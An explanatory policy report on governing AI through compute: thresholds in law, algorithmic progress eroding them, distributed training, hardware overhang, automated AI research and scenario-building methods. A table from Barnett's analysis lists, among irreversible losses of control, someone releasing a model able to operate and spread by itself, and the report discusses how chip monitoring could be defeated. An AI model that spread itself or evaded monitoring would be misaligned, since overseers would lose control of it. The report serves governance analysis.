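Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second. The supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

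Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other inputs and the finished model on each property.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements and could change. For example, Huawei already fills large data centres with chips it designs itself, though at a higher cost.

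All four properties describe the hardware and don't determine how much of it a dangerous model needs. A government that knew the location of every large cluster would still have little control over AI if anyone could train such a model on a few chips. Sastry and colleagues accept this and list algorithmic progress among the limits of their approach.

### What each kind of rule assumes

Governments can use compute in several ways, and each depends on different assumptions.

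| Rule | What the authority does | What has to be true about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Makes developers declare training runs above a certain size | Developers can measure it, and most models that deserve attention use a lot of it |
| Licensing | Forbids large runs without permission | The authority can also detect unlicensed runs and judge a run before it starts |
| Export controls | Deny advanced chips to certain countries | Few companies make the chips, substitutes are worse, and buyers can't easily get them another way |
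| Verified international cap | States ban all runs above a limit and check on each other | Nobody can train a dangerous model below the limit, and very few chips escape monitoring |

Reporting thresholds can work even if compute is only loosely connected to danger, because mistakes have minor consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registering a system does a developer little harm and gives the government a much better view of frontier development. Developers can also report before training begins, since they plan large runs in detail. Their figures are harder to verify. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK had no independent technical way to do so.

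Under a licensing system, a refusal could block a company's next product, so the regulator needs better grounds than a count of operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, which is an imperfect guide to risk. A regulator could use compute to decide who must apply for a licence and judge each application on other evidence. But it couldn't test a model that hasn't been trained yet, so it would have to base its decision on the developer's plans, security and earlier models.

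Export controls depend most on the concentrated supply chain. The American restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 covered advanced chips bound for China, as well as chipmaking equipment. According to Ansari, such controls rely on abilities they don't themselves provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when intermediaries divert it through another country, and stopping restricted customers from renting similar chips from cloud companies.

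Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that export controls and compute thresholds are both based on the belief that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. However, better algorithms probably weaken export controls less than they weaken thresholds. A threshold no longer covers a capability once developers can reach it with less compute than the threshold specifies. Export controls still put a country with fewer chips at a disadvantage as long as extra compute lets developers train better models or run more copies of them.

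A verified international cap is the most demanding form of compute governance, because it allows any training run below the limit, however dangerous the resulting model, and because monitoring has to withstand deception by a state. Ansari judges that some monitoring tools are ready, such as cloud companies' billing records. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster but can't by itself distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

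Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year, it would be 420 to 6,600 times lower by the time these chips were common. *The Closing Window* suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of the models they already had.

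### The thresholds in law

The two best-known thresholds in force in 2026 differ by a factor of ten.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
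| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government, share safety test results and report on security | Revoked in January 2025 |

The executive order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H800s at their theoretical maximum speed. At 30% of that speed, such a cluster would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks.

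The EU amended its AI law in 2026, mainly to postpone some of its provisions. The National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August as the start of enforcement.

The threshold is controversial. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and letting developers contest the presumption that their model poses a systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

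Recent models show how much the choice of threshold matters. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above both the European and Californian thresholds. GPT-5 used very roughly 6 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, below both, even though it scored almost the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

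These estimates are uncertain, and the EU's count can include compute that Epoch AI leaves out, such as that used to generate training data. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. But the Commission first has to learn that the model exists, and by then the developer may have published the weights.

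### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = 10²⁶ / gᵗ.

The table shows the result for a threefold and a tenfold annual fall, two rates within the range of published estimates.

| Time from now | Threefold fall each year | Tenfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
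| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |

At the rental prices used earlier for Grok 4, the original run would cost about $140 million to $280 million. Three years later, reaching the same capability would cost $5 million to $10 million at the slower rate, or $140,000 to $280,000 at the faster one. The compute required would drop below the EU's threshold after about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster one.

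Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more models each year, because developers also train with more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, with more added each year than the year before. A regulator could therefore have to supervise dozens of models that are no longer near the frontier, yet miss a new model that used less compute to reach a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP.

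Regulators can move the threshold, but Heim and Koessler (2024) show in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there are reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models it covers are fairly safe and the growing number of small developers who would otherwise have to comply. Ansari notes that the EU's law allows updates to the threshold but contains no automatic formula for them.

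The choice depends on what the rule is for. A threshold meant to catch unfamiliar capabilities can rise with the largest training runs. A threshold meant to catch one dangerous capability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, has to fall as fast as the compute needed for that capability. In the tenfold case, it would reach 10²³ FLOP in three years, low enough to cover runs that a well-funded university group could afford. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide limit on training compute, argues that regulators should have the power to revise thresholds quickly. Quick revisions would keep the threshold up to date, but inspectors would still have to watch all the developers it newly covered.

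### Does compute predict danger?

Some critics think compute was a poor measure from the start. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the connection between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. No government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so they can't say where the threshold should be. Models far below either threshold already cause harm, for example by producing toxic text or leaking private data.

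Hooker's main evidence is that small models now often beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms the older BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. But the laws are based on training compute, not parameters, and a small model can take as much compute to train as a large one if it learns from more text. Many of the comparisons are between newer and older models, so they show that methods improved over time, not that compute makes little difference among models of the same age. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier, but efficiency varies so much among smaller models that compute alone can be misleading, as Hooker argues.

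Heim and Koessler largely accept that compute is a poor predictor of danger. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, which tends to bring more capabilities and, in turn, more risk, but each connection is loose. They defend compute thresholds as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Regulators can apply the filter before a model exists, outsiders such as cloud companies can help check compliance, and small developers are spared the burden. Tests of the model should then determine most of its safety measures. The EU uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users.

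Using a compute threshold as a first filter is a good defence against the complaint that it covers harmless models, because later tests can clear them. The defence is weaker against the complaint that it misses dangerous models, because those below the threshold may go unexamined. As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models with less compute, so a greater number can fall below the threshold.

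Changes in training have added to the problem. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, if it weakened at all. A year later, Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pre-training compute. Reasoning training also seemed to improve models more per operation than pre-training did. Adding the two together therefore understates the importance of reasoning training, while counting only pre-training could miss most of the compute used in training.

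Distillation poses a different problem, because rules typically count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. A regulator could add the teacher's compute, but then any small model that learned from a large one might exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold can correct for better pre-training methods, but regulators would still have to decide which operations should count.

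Hooker proposes setting a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and replacing compute as the sole test with an index that combines several measures. The automatic threshold would keep the regulator's workload from growing faster than the number of models. But a dangerous capability is still dangerous when the models that have it are no longer in the top few per cent, so this rule would suit unfamiliar risks better than a known dangerous capability that keeps getting cheaper to build.

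The filter defence also doesn't apply to a cap, which decides directly which training runs may go ahead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead defends a cap by arguing that tests can't detect dangers nobody has thought of, so uncertainty about what larger models will do is a reason to limit their size. Hooker concludes from the same uncertainty that no particular limit has a sound basis. Both points can be right, since a cautious government may want a limit even if it can't justify the exact number. But a cap has to assume that models below the limit are safe, and the uncertainty gives no reason to think so.

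### Rules for companies instead of models

A government could avoid some of these difficulties by regulating developers as organisations. Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest this as a way to get around defining exactly which kinds of compute count. A company above a certain size would have to manage risks across all its work, including experiments, models it uses only internally, and the software that connects its models to outside tools.

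Company-based rules fit what is known about how the leading developers use compute. OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, so a rule about final runs leaves most of the activity uncovered. Company-based rules also keep applying to big companies when training becomes more efficient. A developer that needs a tenth of the compute for last year's model will probably use the freed compute to train a better one.

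California already combines the two approaches. A developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks only if it has trained a model above the threshold and, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Caputo suspects that European regulators also rely in practice on knowing which few companies matter.

A test based on revenue or total spending works less well for followers. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was only about a fifth of California's limit, yet a later Z.ai model could build working attacks on Firefox. A lower limit would cover Z.ai but also many companies that do nothing dangerous, because revenue is an even weaker indicator of a model's capabilities than compute. The test would also miss anyone who downloads an open-weight model and modifies it. Company-based rules therefore depend more on there being few leaders than on training being expensive,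 and they do little about capabilities that have already spread.

### When the size of a site stops being a reliable signal

Authorities can also lose the ability to detect training runs that still take enormous amounts of compute. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation uses several data centres at once. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without a central organisation to coordinate them.

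Leading companies already distribute training runs across several data centres, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Google did this for Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI did it for GPT-4.5. As Kryś and colleagues stress, developers still need as many chips as before, so training remains expensive, owning many chips remains an advantage, and export controls still matter. But an inspector who looks only for very large buildings could miss part or all of a run.

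Authorities could track who owns chips and who rents them. The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the news site Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. The article adds that this may change as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips than pre-training does.

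Decentralised training is harder to govern in principle, because no single owner can answer for it or shut it down. But the models decentralised projects had produced by 2025 were much smaller than frontier models and did worse on tests than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any technique the smaller projects invent.

These reassurances apply to the frontier as it moves. They are weaker for a fixed capability, because as the compute it needs falls, so does the number of chips that someone would have to assemble unnoticed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that developers could use distributed hardware to avoid oversight, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection. These measures would require much more information than watching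 a dozen companies does, because authorities would need to know about ordinary chip owners too.

### Which losses governments could reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. He starts from a proposed treaty based on a compute cap and identifies 15 developments that could make the treaty unworkable. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

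| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | States or companies defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
| Strength of the threshold | | Distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute or gain more from running longer |
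| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate and spread by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | |

Gaps in chip monitoring and most of the political problems are the easiest to repair. A state that refuses inspectors this year could admit them later, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm or prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

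Barnett's dependency table shows which of 15 developments could cause others or make their effects worse, though he gives no probabilities. One of the 15 is someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. Eight of the others could lead directly to it, including lost chips, distributed training, better algorithms and states refusing inspections. That model could then automate AI research, which would make restrictions on human researchers much less effective.

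Some losses in the table can lead to others that are harder to reverse. If inspections fail, restrictions on research can fail too, which can lead to better algorithms. Governments might restore the inspections, but the algorithms would remain. Losing track of chips also makes every gain in efficiency more serious, because more people outside the monitored data centres can use it.

These ratings and connections are Barnett's judgements, and he accepts that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. His recommendations include tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing better ways to monitor them, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and starting US-China talks.

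The case for acting early is strongest where a measure imposes little burden and the loss from waiting would be hard to undo, as with keeping records of who buys new chips. The case is weaker for Barnett's suggestion that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing power from cloud companies instead. That would keep chips in a few large data centres, where authorities can find them, but it would also give those companies more power over who can use AI. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of concentration of power as a risk of compute governance.

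Many of these losses would matter less to a government with more modest aims. Barnett notes that rules based on legal liability, or on companies reporting their own safety results, may not need comprehensive monitoring of training. A reporting threshold that misses some models can still provide useful information, but a ban on dangerous training could fail if it misses a single model. A ban therefore depends much more on knowing where the chips are before a new algorithm makes them more powerful.

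## What would a sudden algorithmic breakthrough do when the hardware is already installed?

A sudden breakthrough in training methods would let more organisations build a frontier-level model straight away, because they could use existing chips. It would reduce the leaders' advantage only if the leaders couldn't use the same method on their own, much larger stock of chips, or gained little by doing so. When better methods have appeared in recent years, the leaders have adopted them and bought more chips.

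### Where the idea comes from

A hardware overhang exists when the world already has far more computing hardware than a new AI system needs. Anders Sandberg described an early version of the idea in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If researchers found the algorithms for human-level AI early, the first system would take nearly all the hardware its developers could afford, leaving little for more copies. If the algorithms took decades to find while chips kept improving, developers could immediately run many copies, or faster and larger ones. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that a late breakthrough would be more abrupt and more dangerous than an early one.

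In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) called this a "computing overhang" and warned that AI systems could quickly outnumber people. In *Hardware overhang*, the research group AI Impacts describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and rare for a while.

Modern language models undermine the reassuring part of the 2010 argument. Training now takes so much more compute than running a model that even a developer at the limit of its budget has enough hardware to run a great many copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that the chips used to train a human-level system with current methods could run a million or more copies at once.

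Some people worried about AI risk used to argue that developers should move quickly, so that the best systems would always need a large share of the world's hardware and no single breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them. The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* rejects this argument because researchers are still too far from knowing how to make such systems safe.

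These versions all concern how many copies could run, and running more copies mainly benefits whoever has both the system and the chips. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the term more broadly, for any case where better algorithms get much more out of existing hardware. If the new algorithm reduces the compute needed for training, anyone who owns enough chips could become a developer without waiting for a new data centre.

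### How many owners could become developers?

Suppose the number of organisations that own at least x chips is

N(x) = Bx^(−a),

where B is a constant and a describes how quickly the number of owners falls as x rises. If a breakthrough cuts the chips needed from x to x/k, the number of capable owners becomes

N(x/k) = B(x/k)^(−a) = k^a × N(x).

The next table uses invented numbers and starts with five capable owners.

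| Cut in the chips needed | Capable owners if a = 0.5 | Capable owners if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 16 | 50 |
| 100-fold | 50 | 500 |

When a is small, a few owners hold most of the chips, and there are few medium-sized owners for a breakthrough to bring in.

The real distribution of computing power is very unequal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen. Epoch AI reports separately that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Oracle owned the least of the five, with just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

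These figures allow a rough estimate of the exponent a, although Epoch AI doesn't make one. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so everyone outside the top five owned about 5.8 million. If those owners' holdings follow a single power law starting at Oracle's size, a must be about 0.55 for them to add up to 5.8 million. On this curve, about 18 organisations own at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, 65 own at least 10,000 and 230 own at least 1,000.

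A hundred thousand chips could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about six months, by the calculation at the start of this report. A tenfold breakthrough would cut that to 10,000 chips and raise the number of owners who could match the run in the same time from about 18 to about 65. A hundredfold breakthrough would raise it to about 230. The real numbers could be quite different, because nobody has published a full list of the smaller owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to "Other" and leaves out chips smuggled into China. But the tenfold figure has a firm upper limit, because all the chips outside the top five owners would make up only about 580 blocks of 10,000.

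The count of owners also leaves out organisations that rent their compute, including OpenAI and Anthropic. At the rental prices used earlier, a hundredfold breakthrough would cut the cost of a Grok 4-sized training run from at least $700 million to $7–14 million, which far more than 230 organisations could afford.

They would all want chips at the same time, though, and the chips are already in use. Rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes to tight supply. After a breakthrough, the big cloud companies would have to decide which customers to serve, and some of those companies develop frontier models themselves.

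The number of possible developers also depends on when the breakthrough comes. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a method discovered in 2028 could run on much more installed hardware than one discovered in 2026.

### Whether the lead shrinks or grows

Suppose the leader and follower from the earlier example train with 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new method makes training 100 times as efficient. The table gives their effective compute, measured against the old method.

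| Who can use the method | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 100-fold |
| Both | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 100-fold |
| Only the leader | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 10,000-fold |
| Only the follower | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | None |
| Both, but compute beyond 10²⁶ adds nothing | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | None |

If someone publishes the breakthrough, the same company still leads, but a regulator worried about a dangerous capability suddenly has many more developers to watch. If the leader makes the breakthrough and keeps it secret, the regulator has no more developers to watch than before, but the company's lead becomes very large.

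Leaders may be more likely to make algorithmic breakthroughs, because the value of some methods becomes clear only in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew. Leaders gain a further advantage if a method's benefits grow with scale, as the transformer's did.

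The equal outcomes in the last two rows require unusual conditions. A small developer could find a method the leaders lack, but it would have to keep it secret while it trained and sold a model. Extra compute could also stop helping, either because returns diminish sharply or because the method can't spread one training run over many chips. In that case, a company with a hundred thousand chips could run many experiments at once, but it couldn't train a better model than a company with a thousand.

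The new method also has to suit the installed chips. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that GPUs have presumably become better tailored to transformers since 2019. A method built on very different calculations might use them poorly, which would make the overhang smaller than an estimate based on the number of chips.

### Byrnes's case for AI that needs little compute

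Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace large language models, and the change to be sudden. He thinks it would not rely on training data for its abilities, and that an efficient implementation would need very little compute to go from an untrained state to human-level general intelligence. Researchers could therefore try out ideas much faster than with today's models.

The human brain gives some idea of how little compute training might need after a breakthrough. If, for illustration, a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, twenty years of learning would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, around 1/800 of Grok 4's training run. A thousand rented chips could do that in less than a month for $1 million to $2 million. The assumed speed could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

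Byrnes's case for suddenness also depends on how quickly researchers get the most out of a new method. On one view, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, they soon come close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. On another, there are always many more improvements to find, which together cut the compute needed by orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to discover.

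Byrnes leans towards the first view and thinks the history of language models supports it. He estimates that, apart from the transformer with well-chosen settings, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018. He also guesses that fitting a crude early implementation to its hardware can make it perhaps 20 times as efficient before those gains run out. If a new kind of AI followed the same pattern, its developers would soon have an efficient version and could run it on the many chips already installed around the world.

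Nobody has built such a system, so its low compute requirement is a prediction about an unknown method. Byrnes himself doesn't consider the analogy with language models very strong evidence. The history of those models also gives some reason to expect a high requirement. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains came from methods that work best at large scale. But almost all the examples he found were the transformer and its derivatives, so this is nearly a single case.

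An older objection is that the overhang would probably have disappeared before the breakthrough. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant argued that if extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers would already have used it to improve weaker systems. Another replied that the right algorithm might not work at all until it is complete, but conceded that someone would then have to explain why progress would be so discontinuous. Today's developers do use all the hardware they can get, so idle chips are scarce, but owners could still switch busy chips to a much better system.

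Even if Byrnes is right about compute, cheap training might not produce many leaders. Whoever found the method first could rent chips and run many copies of the resulting AI before anyone else worked it out. The outcome would depend on whether the method stayed secret long enough for them to turn those copies into a lasting advantage.

### Does compute limit AI that does AI research?

AI systems might find the breakthrough themselves. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. If AI takes over AI research entirely, better software could produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the software again. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion.

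Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r. Epoch AI defines r so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If the amount of AI research done each day rises in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so the loop speeds up. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, so the loop slows down.

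Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it, and Epoch AI finds that some errors make the estimates too low while others make them too high. Several estimates assume that software efficiency triples each year, and assuming a tenfold increase instead would make r several times higher. But the estimates also count gains from training existing designs at larger scale as results of research, which makes r look higher than it is.

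A shortage of chips for experiments would make an explosion harder still. For example, if the chip supply is fixed and research output grows only as the square root of the number of AI researchers, an explosion requires r to exceed 2 instead of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic about the pace, concluding that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

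Josephson and his colleagues looked for evidence that compute limits algorithmic progress. They added known improvements to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and measured how much more compute the unmodified model needed to reach the same loss. Three improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention gave no gain in training at this scale. According to the literature, the transformer gives a gain of 10- to 50-fold in large models. Josephson infers that AI researchers would need a lot of compute to find and check the improvements that matter most. The experiments covered only one small model, so the evidence about large models comes from other people's work.

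Tom Davidson, who has argued that an explosion is possible, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world can do fewer frontier-scale training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get. This weakens Davidson's argument as applied to outsiders, but not to the leaders, who have plenty of chips for experiments of that size.

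If most recent gains came from better data, AI systems might keep improving without ever-larger training runs by writing better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Anson Ho of Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously but still expects compute to be a strong constraint. He estimates about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automating AI research.

If compute limits automated research, the companies with the most chips are the most likely to find the next breakthrough. If it doesn't, a small developer with a strong open-weight model has a chance too, although it could run far fewer automated researchers than a company with a million chips.

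### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 is the best recent test of what happens when a more efficient method becomes public. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, whose final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $5.6 million, the figure that became famous in January 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many, on more powerful H100s.

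The $5.6 million covered only V3's final run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. If final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent between $24 million and $47 million on research compute in total. That is still very little by the standards of the leading American companies.

DeepSeek's saving was real but less of a break with the past than it seemed. Josephson attributes it to several improvements, including a mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision calculations, and notes that the most important ones work best at large scale. Epoch AI finds it less surprising that DeepSeek approached o1 so quickly if efficiency was already improving severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation.

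DeepSeek published its weights and described its methods, so the leaders could use them too. They did not slow their chip purchases, as they should have if cheap training had made large stocks of chips unnecessary. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, a slightly faster rise than in the previous year. Its compute budget for 2026 was about three times its 2025 spending. The capital spending of the largest American cloud and internet companies also kept growing by about 70% a year. Bogaart and colleagues report that by June 2026 it had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection.

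In an explanation that Josephson quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says companies spend the savings from better methods on training smarter models because more intelligent systems are so valuable. Amodei has an interest in persuading investors of this, but the spending figures are consistent with it. Demand for AI was rising quickly anyway, so we can't tell from the figures what companies would have spent without DeepSeek.

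The number of leaders didn't grow either. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute were probably all American, and a year later Moonshot had overtaken DeepSeek as the leading follower.

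## How do scenario builders check that compute, actors and regulation fit together?

Scenario builders can split a scenario into separate assumptions and check whether each pair could be true together. If two assumptions are incompatible, the builders can rule out every scenario that contains both. But the check covers only assumptions that the builders have listed separately, and neither the British government nor CFG listed compute intensity separately in their AI scenarios.

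### How the method works

The check is part of general morphological analysis, a method the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky began developing in the 1940s. Tom Ritchey, a former research director at Sweden's defence research agency, later adapted it to policy problems using computers.

*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) illustrates the steps with a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, whose cost came under scrutiny after the Cold War. The analysts first listed parameters, the questions that any shelter policy has to answer, such as which places should have priority. They gave each parameter a short list of values, such as "only largest cities". Choosing one value for each parameter gives a configuration, which is a complete candidate policy. A simplified version of the study has six parameters and 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 2,304 configurations.

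Nobody has to read all 2,304, because the analysts compare values two at a time. If parameter i has vᵢ values, the number of configurations is the product of all the vᵢ, but the number of pairs is only

Σ vᵢvⱼ, summed over every pair of different parameters.

For the shelters this comes to 201. Each new parameter multiplies the number of configurations but only adds to the number of pairs, so checking pairs saves more work as the problem grows. In the next table, each parameter has four values.

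| Parameters | Pairs to judge | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

Giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicts building shelters only in the largest cities, so the analysts removed every configuration that combined the two. Ruling out contradictory pairs in this way typically eliminates 90% or even 99% of configurations, according to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022). The remaining configurations are consistent but not necessarily likely.

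### Three reasons to strike out a pair

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes three kinds of contradiction. The AI examples in the table are new.

| Contradiction | What it rests on | Ritchey's example | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | The meaning of the terms | Equal shelters for all, but only in the largest cities | Only a handful of organisations can afford a frontier model, and dozens have trained one |
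| Empirical | Knowledge of how the world works | Reducing earthquake damage by preventing earthquakes | A developer with a hundredth of its rivals' compute leads them for years with published methods |
| Normative | What people want or will accept | Giving fire services specialised equipment without training them to use it | One company controls the most powerful AI |

Analysts should leave normative judgements until last, after they have worked out which scenarios are possible. For example, many people would find it unacceptable for one company to control the most powerful AI, but a government that excluded that scenario for this reason would have no plan if it happened.

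Empirical judgements can become outdated. Ritchey notes that nobody can prevent an earthquake *yet*, and a new training method could make the AI example in that row possible too.

Some pairs of conditions are neither clearly possible nor clearly impossible, so analysts often grade them. Ritchey normally uses three grades: a good fit, possible but unlikely or problematic, and impossible. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of long-range scenarios for human civilisation, graded 20 pairs of economic, political and social conditions from 0 to 3 and rejected the eight that scored below 2. Only three scenarios remained. A language model supplied arguments about each pair, but people made the decisions.

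### How the British government tied compute to company size

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published two sets of AI scenarios based on this method. For the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), more than 70 experts helped to identify and combine five uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; use; and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. Checking every pair of outcomes for consistency reduced these to 13. From these, the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and interesting.

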